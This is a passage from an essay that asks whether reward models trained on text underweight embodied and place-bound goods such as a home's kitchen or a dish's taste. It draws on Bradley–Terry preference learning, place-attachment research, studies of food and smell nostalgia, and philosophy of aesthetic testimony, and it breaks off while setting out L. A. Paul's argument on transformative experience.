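# Can text-trained value models represent embodied and place-bound goods?

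## What is being asked about value models trained on text?

Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them partly against a *value model*, a learned model that scores outcomes or answers by how good people would find them. The main kind is the *reward model*, a network that developers train on people's choices between written answers to give an answer a single score. Most of what goes into such a model is language. Some of what people care about reaches them through the body or through long acquaintance with one place, such as the taste of a dish, a warm room, or a street someone has walked down for fifty years. The open question is whether value models give such things less weight than the people who live with them do.

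Suppose a woman of 82 asks an assistant whether she should leave the house she has lived in since 1971. Her daughter has found a flat across town, all on one floor, with a walk-in shower, good heating and an alarm cord. The house has steep stairs and a cold bathroom. It also has a kitchen she can work in with the lights off, a pear tree she planted, and the bedroom where her husband died. A sensible adviser might recommend either moving or staying. The question is how the assistant reaches its advice, and especially how it takes the kitchen, the tree and the bedroom into account.

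### From choices to scores

A reward model starts out as a *base model*, a language model that developers have pretrained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. They usually then tune it to answer questions rather than merely continue the passage. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, and a large collection of these picks makes up the *preference data*. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, attributes the method's appeal to the "often inexpressible nature" of what people prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course built on the book, Lambert says that judging is far easier than generating, since people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

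Developers adopted the method specifically to capture what people can't spell out, so it doesn't necessarily fail for goods that resist description. If there is a problem, it is that raters have only text to judge. When a rater compares two answers about soup, they are comparing two paragraphs, and nobody has tasted the soup.

The developers also need a rule that connects choices to scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, sets out the standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

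P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, a coin toss. As A pulls ahead of B, the probability climbs towards 1. Training adjusts the network so that the choices the raters actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

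loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a rater compares two draft replies to the woman. Draft A describes the stairs, the heating and the risk of a fall, and recommends the flat. Draft B gives the same facts, adds what she would lose with the house, and recommends a trial month in the flat before she sells. If the reward model currently scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2, the gap is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts a 69% chance that the rater will choose B. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and the training step raises B's score relative to A's. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the training step pushes the scores harder in the other direction. If 100 raters had compared this pair and 90 had chosen B, the best-fitting gap would be about 2.2.

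Predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The gap also reflects how many raters chose B, not how much any of them cared. This is one way a few people's intense preference can disappear from a *pooled reward*, a single score learned from many raters' choices without a record of who chose what.

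*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of NVIDIA models, describes a value model built by adding a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of a 72-billion-parameter language model. The developers trained it for a single pass through the preference data because they found that longer training did no better. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the values in that layer, which represent what the language model has computed about the prompt and the answer. The layer could contain a great deal of information about old houses and widowhood that barely affects the score.

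Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the raters. The assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert gives the quantity to maximise as

average score − β × D(assistant, starting model)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The second term keeps the assistant from wandering off into odd text that happens to score well. It also means that the assistant's advice about houses comes partly from the pretrained model and partly from the reward.

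In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". That is a good reason to study them, but an assistant's values also come from other sources. Some developers train the assistant directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues point out that this captures equivalent preferences from the same records. Others add different signals, and the RLHF Book now treats preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes rewards for answers a program can check. In the September 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, while still engaging crowd workers for "preference selection".

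The objection that a home of fifty-five years cannot be a number, and so no reward model can represent it, settles the matter too quickly. Lambert has some sympathy for the general complaint. A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste and the rater's own culture into one score. The classical justification for doing so, von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, rests on conditions that human preferences mostly violate, because preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes cyclic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reply that the Bradley–Terry model is a local approximation and does not imply that human values are literally scalar. On this view, developers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts fresh comparisons and how the assistant then behaves.

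Both points are fair, but neither applies specifically to the pear tree. If a single number distorts everything, it distorts the heating bill too. To support the worry about the house, we need a reason why reducing goods to one number would distort some more than others.

### Embodied and place-bound goods

The question concerns two kinds of goods, which often occur together. An *embodied good* is something people value through bodily experience, such as a flavour, a smell, warmth or ease of movement. A *place-bound good* is something people value because it belongs to a particular place, so a similar place elsewhere does not replace it.

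A hot bath is an embodied good but not a place-bound one, since any hot bath will do. The bedroom where a widow's husband died is place-bound regardless of how it feels to stand in it, and an exact copy across town would be worth little to her, perhaps less than nothing. Her kitchen is both, because she values being able to find the drawers by feel, which she can do only there.

Some of the flat's practical advantages are also embodied goods, since it is warmer and she could get into the shower with less fear. A value model that neglected all embodied goods might therefore push her towards either home. But the flat's bodily advantages are easy to put into a written answer, which can cite the heating, the number of steps and the rate of falls among people over 80. There is no similar figure for the kitchen. If there is a bias, it may be less against bodily goods in general than against those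 for which nobody keeps statistics.

### Missing, unused or underweighted

An assistant could go wrong about the house in three ways, and each can happen without the others.

The information may be missing. Ask the assistant what people lose when they leave a home after half a century, and the answer is thin or wrong. It might treat the loss as a stock of memories that photographs can carry to the flat, with nothing about the ease of moving through rooms the body has learned by heart. An assistant with this gap could still raise the subject without prompting and give the loss, as it describes it, all the weight in the world. It would then advise her, at length and with feeling, to take plenty of photographs. (Ignorance of the pear tree itself is a separate matter. No adviser can know about the tree until she mentions it, and the remedy is to ask her.)

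The information may also be present but go unused. When asked directly about leaving an old home, the assistant gives an account that she would recognise as her own. When asked only "Should I move?", it compares only stairs, heating, cost and the distance to the hospital. If she then brings up the house herself, the assistant gives it proper weight and changes its advice. Its information and weighing are sound, but a person who doesn't think to raise the subject, or feels too foolish to, doesn't benefit from them.

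The remaining possibility is *underweighting*, which means giving a good less influence on a choice than the people affected give it, even when the description of the good is correct. Here the assistant raises the house unprompted and describes the loss well, but recommends the flat for a slightly better shower, a trade she would refuse. This failure is the hardest to spot from the outside because the answer reads as thoughtful.

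A reward model gives no advice, so for it the same distinctions have to show up in scores. Information is missing if the model cannot tell a true account of the loss from a false one and scores them alike. It goes unused if the model can tell them apart when the prompt mentions the house, but scores draft B no higher than draft A when the prompt does not. For underweighting, go back to the gap of 0.8. Suppose that people in the woman's position, reading both drafts, would choose B 90 times in 100. Their choices imply a gap of 2.2. The reward model has the direction right and the size wrong, and an assistant in training would give up the paragraph about the house for any improvement elsewhere worth more than 0.8. (Even this is too neat. Draft B is also longer, and length by itself can raise a score.)

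Underweighting, unlike the other two, has to be judged against a standard, and the standard is what the affected people themselves care about. Staying is not always the right advice by that standard. Some 82-year-olds are glad to leave a cold house, and an assistant that agrees with one of them has not underweighted anything. An assistant can also make the opposite error and value old homes so highly that it persuades a frail person to stay in a house with stairs.

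If a language model describes the smell of a kitchen perfectly, we know it has the information, but not whether it will bring up the kitchen in a conversation about moving or how much weight it will give the kitchen against a walk-in shower.

### How far "text-trained" still applies in 2026

Leading models no longer learn from text alone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template with rows for text, images, audio, video and "other". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists the same four kinds of material.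 Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists text and images but marks audio and video "Not applicable".

None of the three companies entered anything under "other", where taste, smell, touch or bodily sensation would presumably go. OpenAI and Anthropic marked the row as not applicable and Google left it blank.

An empty row is limited evidence, because these documents are not careful. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades them, gave all three a C or C+ for transparency and found that vague and incomplete entries were a general problem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the template largely as a help to copyright holders, and no one designed it as an inventory of the senses. Still, the same gap appears in a robotics model, where one would least expect it. Google DeepMind (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as the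 inputs to Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that reasons about the physical world for robots. It seems safe to say that the general-purpose models behind today's assistants have learned from pictures and often from sound, but not from taste, smell, touch or a body's internal sensations.

Even the sound and video arrive partly as words. OpenAI describes its audio as "represented in part through transcripts" and its video as coming partly through captions and metadata. A model trained on a billion pictures can also learn a lot about what a steep staircase looks like, and might judge the woman's own staircase from a photograph. But it has to learn what the cold bathroom feels like at six in the morning from what people have written or said about cold bathrooms, or from how people look when they are standing in one.

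The preference stage has changed less. Anthropic lists preference data under both images and text, so some comparisons evidently involve pictures. But Claude Fable 5.1 outputs only text, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a text-output model, so raters choose between two written responses even when the prompt includes an image.

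## What do people value in food, places and the remembered past?

Raters who compare texts about food and places have experience of both. What a value model could lose from that experience depends on what people value in it. Geographers and psychologists have studied this for fifty years, mostly without considering AI. They describe goods that depend on a person's own history, that a close copy fails to replace, that vary a great deal from one person to the next, and that people struggle to put into words. Any of these properties would cause trouble for a model that learns a single score from many strangers' choices between texts. But the evidence for them is uneven, and it is weakest for the claim people make with the most feeling, that there is no substitute for what they value.

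### How a location becomes a place

In *Place*, the geographer Tuan (1975) defines place as "a center of meaning constructed by experience". Without that experience, there is only space, which consists of position, distance and floor area. Cao, Yu and Xu (2021), in *City vs. Town residents’ place attachment, perceptions and support for tourism development*, summarise his view as being that space is undifferentiated until people get to know it and give it value. By that definition, the flat across town is still mostly space to the woman of 82, and it could become a place only if she lived there.

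Places in this sense can be as large as a nation or as small as a chair. Tuan's example is a rocking chair between his fireplace and a curtained window. His family recognised it as his, and nobody could move it without disturbing him a little. Most rocking chairs are only furniture, so an atlas could not identify such places from the objects alone.

He also had a theory about why people find it hard to talk about home. We can put what we see and think into pictures, maps and sentences that everyone can inspect, but he held that the sensations of taste, smell and touch, which he called passive modes of experience, stay private. Since we know our homes largely through these modes, he concluded that we can never make our feelings about home fully explicit. He argued for this but did not measure it. He also made an exception for artists and writers, which matters a great deal for what a model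 can learn from text.

Another of his remarks is easier to test. He thought people are seldom conscious of their feeling for a hearth or a bed until something threatens it. Psychologists have built the same idea into their definitions of place attachment. *Community Place Attachment and its Role in Social Capital Development* (Mihaylov and Perkins, 2013) starts from a 1992 definition of it as positive bonds that develop over time, "sometimes occurring without awareness". If that is right, the woman may not mention her kitchen because she hasn't noticed how much she relies on it. A rater imagining himself in her position may not notice either, and then the preference data would omit the kitchen even though nobody had judged it unimportant.

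Tuan suspected that people write far more about some places than others. Artists have supplied ready images and phrases for farms and wilderness, mostly from the visitor's point of view. He thought city people voice their frustrations but find their satisfactions, such as a chat on the stoop or a thick Sunday newspaper, too ordinary to describe. If he was right, a large body of text would contain more about mountains than about street corners, and more complaints about street corners than praise. He was writing in 1975, long before people began posting about everyday life online, so the balance may have changed.

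Another geographer, Relph (1976), distinguished in *On the Identity of Places* between the identity *of* a place, the persistent sameness that lets us tell it from other places, and identity *with* a place, a person's sense of belonging to it. His scheme runs from outsideness to insideness, and at the deepest level of insideness a person is immersed in a place without reflecting on it. In an interview with Amex Essentials, he discussed the opposite condition, placelessness, as found in airports, expressways and hotels that planners standardise so that they will work anywhere. He didn't treat it as simply bad, because travel would be impossible or incredibly slow if everywhere were utterly distinctive. The flat's walk-in shower is placeless in this way, and a good part of its appeal is that the daughter knows what it will be like before anyone has used it.

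Not everyone wants rootedness all the time. According to the publisher's description of *Space and place*, Tuan holds that "place is security and space is freedom", and that people are attached to place and long for space.

These writers were interpreting experience, but a psychologist who wants to study attachment has to break it into parts. Scannell and Gifford's 2010 framework, which Mihaylov and Perkins call perhaps the most comprehensive, divides it into the person (the individual or group who is attached), the process (what they feel, think and do about the place) and the place itself, including its physical features and the people in it. For the woman, the person might be her alone or her whole family. The process includes grief for her husband, the memory of planting a tree, and the habit of cooking in the dark. The place might be the house, the garden or the street. This matters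 for the advice, because if she moved to a smaller house on the same street, she would keep the street but lose the house and garden.

Information scientists face a related difficulty when they try to store places in a database. Purves, Winter and Kuhn (2019), in *Places in Information Science*, propose treating a place as an object that results from "a shared identification of a location". On their account, a single tree in a forest isn't a place until people share a way of identifying it. A corner shop that closed decades ago can still be a place to the people who went there as children. The woman's pear tree would qualify if her family knows it as hers. If it means something only to her, their definition excludes it, whereas Tuan's would include it.

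### What the attachment scales measure

The most widely used questionnaires measure two kinds of place attachment. *Place identity* is an emotional attachment to a place associated with feelings and relationships that give a person's life meaning. *Place dependence* is a functional attachment, based on how well a place supports what someone wants to do. Williams and Vaske (2003), in *The Measurement of Place Attachment*, give the example of a keen kayaker who keeps returning to a mediocre river because it is close to home. The woman's attachment to her kitchen is largely dependence, and her attachment to the bedroom is largely identity. Her attachment to the tree could be either, depending on whether she still makes jam from its fruit.

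Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, with the place's name substituted for X. Statements about identity include "I feel 'X' is a part of me" and "Visiting 'X' says a lot about who I am". Statements about dependence include "'X' is the best place for what I like to do" and "No other place can compare to 'X'". Williams and Vaske gave twelve such statements to students at Colorado State University and analysed the answers of the 65 who had visited all four places: a national park, a river, a mountain pass and a reservoir ten minutes from campus. They also reanalysed three larger samples, including about 2,000 visitors to Shenandoah National Park. In every data set, a model that treated identity and dependence as two kinds of attachment fitted the answers better than a model with only one kind.

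One of the earlier studies they review found that people with high place dependence were more likely to support new amenities and trails, while people with high place identity were less likely to. Two people can both love a place and want opposite things done to it. Someone who depends on her house for what it lets her do might welcome a stairlift that someone else would refuse.

The most useful result for a value model is Williams and Vaske's breakdown of why the students' ratings differed. They estimated how much of the difference arose because some places are more lovable than others, how much because some people get attached to everything, and how much because particular people have bonds with particular places.

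| Source of differences in ratings | Place identity | Place dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Which place it is | 8% | 3% |
| Which person is rating | 12% | 15% |
| This person with this place | 47% | 25% |
| The questionnaire items, alone or combined with person or place | 10% | 16% |
| Everything else, including error | 22% | 40% |

A model given only which of the four places a student was rating could account for about 8% of the variation in place identity. Adding how readily that student gets attached to places in general would raise this to 20%. The largest share, 47%, depends on the particular pairing of person and place, which a pooled reward cannot capture unless the person says something about it in the prompt. These figures come from 65 students rating places they went for recreation, so I would not apply the 47% to houses.

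Some of that pairing is easy to learn by asking. Students who had visited the national park at most twice in the past year averaged 3.02 on place identity, while those who had visited seven or more times averaged 4.13. The pattern was similar at the reservoir but less regular at the mountain pass, where students with three to six visits scored lowest. People visit places they already love, so the visits may not have caused the attachment. Even so, an adviser who asks how long someone has lived in a house and what she does there will learn part of what the place's name leaves out.

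On place dependence scales, people answer questions about substitutes inconsistently. For one item, respondents rate how far they would refuse to swap the site for another area when doing what they do there, and their answers correlate well with the rest of the scale. For a reversed item, they rate whether they would enjoy the same activities "just as much at a similar site". People who reject substitutes should disagree with this, but among the Colorado students, answers were statistically unrelated to place dependence at three of the four sites and only weakly related at the fourth. Williams and Vaske attribute the item's uneven results to its negative wording, and reversed items are often unreliable because respondents skim. But a hiker who would never give up a favourite trail might also enjoy the next valley just as much if she had to go there. The scale mostly measures whether people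 would refuse a substitute, which is different from whether they would be worse off with one.

Later researchers have adapted these scales to older people. *Serial Mediation of Environmental Preference and Place Attachment*, a study of elderly people's moods and the streets they walk on, applies ten of the statements to the respondent's own street, such as "No other place can compare to this street". It omits the reversed item. In Taiwan, *The Role of Place Attachment* measures attachment among older residents with eight questions, including "How sad would you feel if you had to leave your neighborhood?" That question comes closest to the woman's situation, but it also asks residents to predict how they would feel.

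### Losing a home

To check such forecasts, we need people who have lost a place. Tuan mentions the working-class West End of Boston, whose residents thought of their neighbourhood as a stretch of street or a corner rather than as the district planners had named. The city demolished the West End in the late 1950s for urban renewal. The psychologist Marc Fried followed the people it displaced, and his *Grieving for a Lost Home* (1963) reports how they felt roughly two years after moving. Of 250 women, 26% said they still felt sad or depressed about it, and another 20% had felt that way for between six months and two years. Of 316 men, 38% had grieved for a comparably long time.

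For a large minority the loss was serious and lasting, though many had moved only a short distance and some into better buildings. More than half of the women reported no grief that lasted that long. The residents had also lost their neighbours, and Fried's percentages don't distinguish grief for the place from grief for the people. Later work suggests that the people matter a lot. In a study that Cao and colleagues cite, attachment to the people in a place was stronger than attachment to its physical features at the level of the house, the neighbourhood and the city.

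A disaster removes the place more abruptly. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck south-eastern Turkey within about nine hours, killing more than 53,000 people and leaving about 1.5 million homeless. Şen and Şen (2026), in *Spatial traces of trauma*, asked 95 people aged 18 to 24 in the city of Malatya to write down what home had meant to them before the earthquakes and what it meant now. The earthquakes had destroyed or heavily damaged all of their homes. The two researchers, who had also lived through the earthquakes, sorted the answers into themes.

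Before, the participants wrote about comfort, trust, shared family life and belonging, and afterwards about sleeplessness, fear, silence and longing. One said that the warmth and peace were gone and that they would move into a caravan if they could. Another wanted the old home environment back but could no longer find comfort in a house, because houses now frightened them. This second answer complicates the idea of a place-bound good, because what the person missed had depended on never having to wonder whether the ceiling would hold. An exact copy of the old house wouldn't have helped them, and perhaps the old house itself, repaired, wouldn't have either.

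The study has limits as a measure of loss. It has no comparison group, and the participants described their earlier homes only after losing them, when almost any home might seem like a refuge. It also concerns trauma as much as attachment. But it gives a good idea of what people say they valued, and very little of that concerns the building's features.

However, a body of research shows that people misjudge how long a loss will hurt. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert tested this in 2003 at a university that assigns students to residential houses by lottery. Students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but their house later made little difference to how happy they were. In forecasting, they had concentrated on location and architecture, which varied between houses, and had neglected social life, which was much the same everywhere and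 mattered more. Gilbert and colleagues had earlier asked academics awaiting a tenure decision how happy they would be if refused. Academics who had been refused tenure were happier than this group predicted. The researchers' explanation is that people don't foresee how much they will reinterpret a bad event and rearrange their lives around it.

I don't think the lottery settles the question about the house. The students were about twenty, and they lost a building they had hoped to live in, not a home where they had lived through the end of a marriage. Fried's widows and grandmothers seem closer to the woman's situation, and nearly half of the women in his sample took more than six months to recover. But the research on forecasts does make "I could never be happy anywhere else" weaker evidence that she couldn't be.

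It also shows a problem with measuring underweighting against the weight that the affected people give a good. The woman might value the house highly now but be glad a year after moving that she left. A value model that matched her present feelings would then overstate her future ones, while one that matched the average mover's later contentment would override what she says she wants. Later contentment also doesn't prove that she lost nothing, since people can adapt to the absence of things they would still rather have, and philosophers have separate arguments for keeping particular things that don't depend on mood. Anyone who tests a reward model for underweighting will have to say which of these standards they are using.

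### How people learn to like what they eat

Food differs from place in that cooks can make a dish again. Most of the embodied goods of eating are therefore repeatable, although the eater varies.

What people call the taste of a soup comes from several senses. The tongue detects sweetness, sourness, saltiness, bitterness and the savoury quality called umami. Aromas travel from the mouth up the back of the throat to the nose, and account for most of the difference between chicken and mushroom soup. Texture, temperature and the burn of pepper come through touch and pain receptors. The eater experiences all this as a single sensation in the mouth. In 1982 the psychologist Paul Rozin argued that smelling through the nostrils and smelling from the mouth are almost two different senses, after finding that people had trouble recognising by mouth an aroma they had learned by sniffing. Someone who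 has smelled a soup cooking but hasn't eaten it therefore has only partial information about how it tastes.

Liking is largely learned, beyond a few inborn tendencies such as a newborn's pleasure in sweetness and dislike of bitterness. Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied how people in a Mexican village come to like chilli even though eating it hurts. Small children dislike it, and adults eat it at every meal without pressing it on them. Between about five and eight, the children begin adding it to their own food. Exposure alone can't fully explain this change, because the village's dogs and pigs ate chilli-laced scraps for years and seemed to get no fonder of it, and the children were also watching people they cared about enjoy it.

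Exposure partly explains which foods people like. In a 1982 experiment, Patricia Pliner had volunteers taste unfamiliar tropical fruit juices up to twenty times, and the more often they had tasted a juice, the better they liked it. The process can start before birth, long before a child can explain a preference in words. Julie Mennella and colleagues reported in 2001 that babies whose mothers had drunk carrot juice in late pregnancy or while breastfeeding made fewer faces of distaste at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain.

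This makes food preferences depend on personal history, but much of that history is shared. Paul Rozin liked to say that if you could ask an adult only one question to learn what they like to eat, it should be about their culture or ethnic group. Cuisines have recurring combinations of seasonings, such as soy sauce, rice wine and ginger in much of Chinese cooking. The food writer Elisabeth Rozin called these combinations flavour principles, and they can make a new vegetable taste familiar. A model trained on text can learn these patterns because many cookbooks record them. Predictions of what individuals within a culture like are much less accurate. Parents' food preferences correlate only weakly with their children's, which Paul Rozin called the family paradox.

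People also value a dish for what it means to them, apart from how it tastes. Troisi and Gabriel (2011), in *Chicken soup really is good for the soul*, proposed that comfort food appeals to people because they associate it with relationships. In their first experiment, eating chicken soup brought words about relationships more readily to mind, but only in people who already counted it as a comfort food. In the second, writing about a comfort food protected people from feeling lonely after the researchers had them think about a conflict with someone close, but only if they had secure relationships. This fits the proposal, since people with few happy memories of shared meals have fewer good associations with the food.

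Different people find comfort in different soups. Popular Science's *Why we crave 'comfort food'* gives the example of ajiaco, the Colombian soup of chicken, potato and corn, and concludes that the psychological connection matters more than the food. If so, substitution works differently for comfort food than for houses. A Colombian in Oslo can't replace ajiaco with an equally nourishing Norwegian soup, but any well-made ajiaco may do, even if it isn't her grandmother's. The value attaches to the kind of dish, and only sometimes to a particular cook or kitchen.

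### Nostalgia, smell and words

Nostalgia is a sentimental longing for one's own past. To induce it, psychologists usually ask one group to recall an event that makes them nostalgic and another to recall an ordinary event. Both groups write about their event for a few minutes and then report how nostalgic they feel. *Self in relationships, nostalgically* (Sedikides, 2025) reports four experiments on nostalgia's effects, including one with 2,521 people across 28 regions and one with 416 people in Gaza. Nostalgia increased participants' sense of connection to others, which in turn predicted higher self-esteem, and this pathway held across age, gender and measures of culture. People across cultures seem to value the remembered past partly because it makes them feel connected to others, though what they remember may differ.

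Food reliably triggers nostalgia. In *Same emotion, different stimuli*, participants look at pictures of food for ten seconds each and rate them from 1 to 7 for familiarity, comfort and nostalgic value. The number of pictures a person rates at 6 or above serves as a measure of how prone that person is to nostalgia. The psychologist Chelsea Reid and colleagues reported four studies in *Food nostalgia and food comfort* (2025). In the first, people imagined twelve foods, and in the second they tasted twelve flavour samples. In both, the more nostalgic a food made them, the more comfort they got from it. In the other two studies, both preregistered, participants imagined and wrote about eating either a personally nostalgic food or one they ate regularly. The nostalgic food gave more comfort by making people feel more connected to others, although the relation between nostalgia and comfort was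 more complicated than in the first two studies.

In three of those four studies, nobody ate anything. People can get much of what a nostalgic dish gives them by thinking and writing about it, so this good is at least partly accessible through language. But the participants were writing about their own food, and the experiments didn't test whether a stranger reading those paragraphs would learn how much the dish was worth to the writer.

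Smell seems to be even more powerful. *Nostalgia evocation through seasonality-conscious purchasing behavior revealed by online survey* cites one study in which smells evoked nostalgia in about 54% of trials and another in which music did so in about 26%. The comparison is loose because these were separate experiments with their own smells and songs. *A three-factor benefits framework for understanding consumer preference for scented household products* reviews earlier work and reports that the memories smells bring back tend to come from before the age of ten and are vivid, emotional and rare.

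The largest effect comes from an experiment with only ten people. In *Brain–Immune Interaction Accompanying Odor-Evoked Autobiographic Memory*, participants smelled a nostalgic scent and a control scent that they judged about equally strong. Their nostalgia ratings differed with t = 8.12. Dividing by the square root of ten gives an effect of about 2.6 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. But this comparison was a check that the nostalgic scent evoked nostalgia, so the researchers needed a big difference before they could study anything else. The effect on pleasant mood was far smaller, about 0.7 standard deviations. The paper reports it as significant, but with ten people its t of 2.16 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 2.26.

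Experiments that compare a smell with its name matter more for a model that learns from text. *The Role of Odor-Evoked Memory in Psychological and Physiological Health* describes two. Willander and Larsson gave healthy older adults smells, the words for those smells, or both, and the memories evoked by smells were significantly more pleasant than those evoked by words. Arshamian and colleagues found that, for people in their twenties, smells brought back more intense and more positive memories than the names of those smells did.

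This supports Tuan's claim that smell resists language, but less strongly than it might appear, because the participants got only a one-word label, which conveys very little of what language can. Nobody compared the smell with a page of good description, or with a question about whose kitchen smelled like that. The phenomenon even takes its popular name from a written passage, in which Proust's narrator dips a madeleine in his tea and remembers his childhood.

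People may rarely describe some memories even though they could, which is a simpler obstacle than indescribability. Reviewing the earliest experiments, *Development of the function of autobiographical memories evoked by odor scale* notes that people had thought and spoken of their smell-cued memories less often than of memories cued in other ways. Asking people about these memories might be enough if they can describe them but mostly don't. It won't be enough if words fail them even when they try, and the odour experiments don't show which problem is greater.

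## Must one have experienced a good to value it correctly?

The odour experiments did not show whether people are unable to describe what a smell brings back or just don't describe it. Some philosophers would say this hardly matters, because a person can judge certain goods only after experiencing them, even with a perfect description. If they are right, a model that has learned about soup and old houses from text will misjudge both, however much text it is trained on.

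A lot depends on what "judge" covers, as three people who know the woman of 82 illustrate. A removal man has emptied hundreds of family homes and can tell within ten minutes which owners will cry in the bare kitchen, though he has never minded moving himself. A friend sold her own home four years ago and remembers reaching in the dark for a light switch that wasn't there. She hated the move and now tells everybody not to do it, including a neighbour who can no longer manage the stairs. The daughter has never lost a home and can't imagine minding, but she has seen her mother's face when the subject comes up and has stopped urging her to move to the flat.

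The removal man predicts the grief, the friend knows it first-hand, and the daughter gives it due weight, but none of them does all three. A value model has to predict such grief and give it due weight, so the philosophers' arguments are a problem for it only if one of those tasks requires knowing the grief first-hand.

### The acquaintance principle

In *Art and Its Objects* (1980), the philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to an idea he called "well-entrenched" (quoted in a later paper, *The Acquaintance Principle*). According to the principle, judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and one person cannot pass them on to another "except within very narrow limits". On this view, someone who reads that a painting is superb can repeat the claim but hasn't judged the painting. If we extend the principle to flavour,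 someone who has only read about a soup hasn't judged its taste.

Kant wrote in 1790 that a hundred voices praising a poem will not force the agreement of a man who doesn't find it beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) notes that Wollheim treated the principle as close to a truism and did not argue for it. Later philosophers have had to supply the arguments, and they rely heavily on how certain remarks sound. People can say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal just because someone told them so. But "*Guernica* is harrowing" sounds wrong from someone who has never seen the painting, and adding "but I haven't seen it" makes it sound worse.

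One argument for the principle goes as follows:

1. Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary ones, such as shape and colour, but no law leads from the ordinary qualities to the aesthetic ones.
2. Each beautiful thing is therefore beautiful in its own way.
3. To understand the claim that a thing is beautiful, one has to grasp its particular way of being beautiful.
4. Only first-hand experience provides that grasp, so nobody can learn from a report that a thing is beautiful.

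The philosopher Malcolm Budd rejects the third step. To understand that a door is green, a person needs to have seen green things, but doesn't need to have seen that door's particular shade. In the same way, a general grasp of beauty is enough to understand a friend who calls a view beautiful.

Budd's reply works well for human listeners but less well for a model trained on text, because the listener in his example has already seen something green. A model has never tasted anything, and we can't tell from the argument alone whether words make up for that. What people born blind know about colour is better evidence on that question.

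Other defenders of the principle grant that reports can give us aesthetic knowledge but hold that we shouldn't rely on them. C. Thi Nguyen argues that we engage with art mainly to make up our own minds, and less to be right. He compares deferring to someone else's verdict to a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. This is a reasonable complaint about an assistant that only tells people what is beautiful, but it gives no reason to think the assistant is wrong, because people who defer can still end up with the correct verdict.

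Philosophers who accept aesthetic testimony call themselves optimists. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aesthetic Testimony*, a review of Jon Robson's book, describes Robson as an unreserved optimist. He denies that testimony about beauty is worse than testimony about most other things, or worse than looking for oneself. Optimists can point out that we spend money and whole evenings on films that friends have praised, which would be odd if we learned almost nothing from praise. We also accept judgements about lost works that nobody alive has seen. But Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, argues that a qualified version of the principle survives the standard counterexamples. *My Delicate Taste* finds no successful argument against testimony, but concedes that optimists must explain why the intuition against it is appealing.

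Even some philosophers sympathetic to testimony worry that the people who give it are unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aaron Meskin thinks snobbery and poor education make people's testimony less reliable about art than about other subjects. Another worry is that listeners can't check whether a critic is reliable. If I share a critic's delight in a painting, I learn that our tastes match, but not that either of us has good taste.

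A value model needs to do little more than match people's tastes. It has to predict how good the people who eat the soup will find it, not whether the soup is truly good. Their reaction is a fact about people, which the acquaintance principle doesn't cover. Wollheim also explicitly exempted moral knowledge, and "Leaving this house would be a serious loss for her, and her daughter should take that into account" is much closer to a moral judgement than to a verdict on a painting. So the principle could be true without ruling out the judgements of the removal man and the daughter.

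The optimists' position also has a weakness when applied to preference data. They mostly defend pure testimony, a verdict given without reasons, on the condition that the speaker is competent. Preference data consist largely of such verdicts. A rater picks draft B, and the record doesn't show whether she preferred it for the pear tree or the tidier paragraphs. She may never have had the kind of loss the drafts describe, so an optimist has no reason to treat her as competent to judge it.

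*On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (Livingston, 2003) describes a version of the principle that concerns value more than knowledge. On this version, even a perfect description can't let us gauge an item's "inherent, experiential value". "Gauge" could mean feeling how good something is, which a text-trained model presumably can't do. It could also mean getting the amount right. We can test that by comparing the model's estimate with the choices of people who have had the experience, and no philosophical argument can settle the result in advance.

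### Choosing a life one has not lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul applies a similar thought to the largest decisions people make. Her best-known case is parenthood. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), she argues that someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like does not choose rationally. Her book adds a more colourful example, which she retells as Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*. Dracula offers to make you a vampire, and your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful. They also say that you can't understand why until you have done it. Her argument has four steps:

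1. We ordinarily make such choices by comparing what our lives would be like under each option.
2. Some experiences are so new in kind that a person can learn what they are like only by having them.
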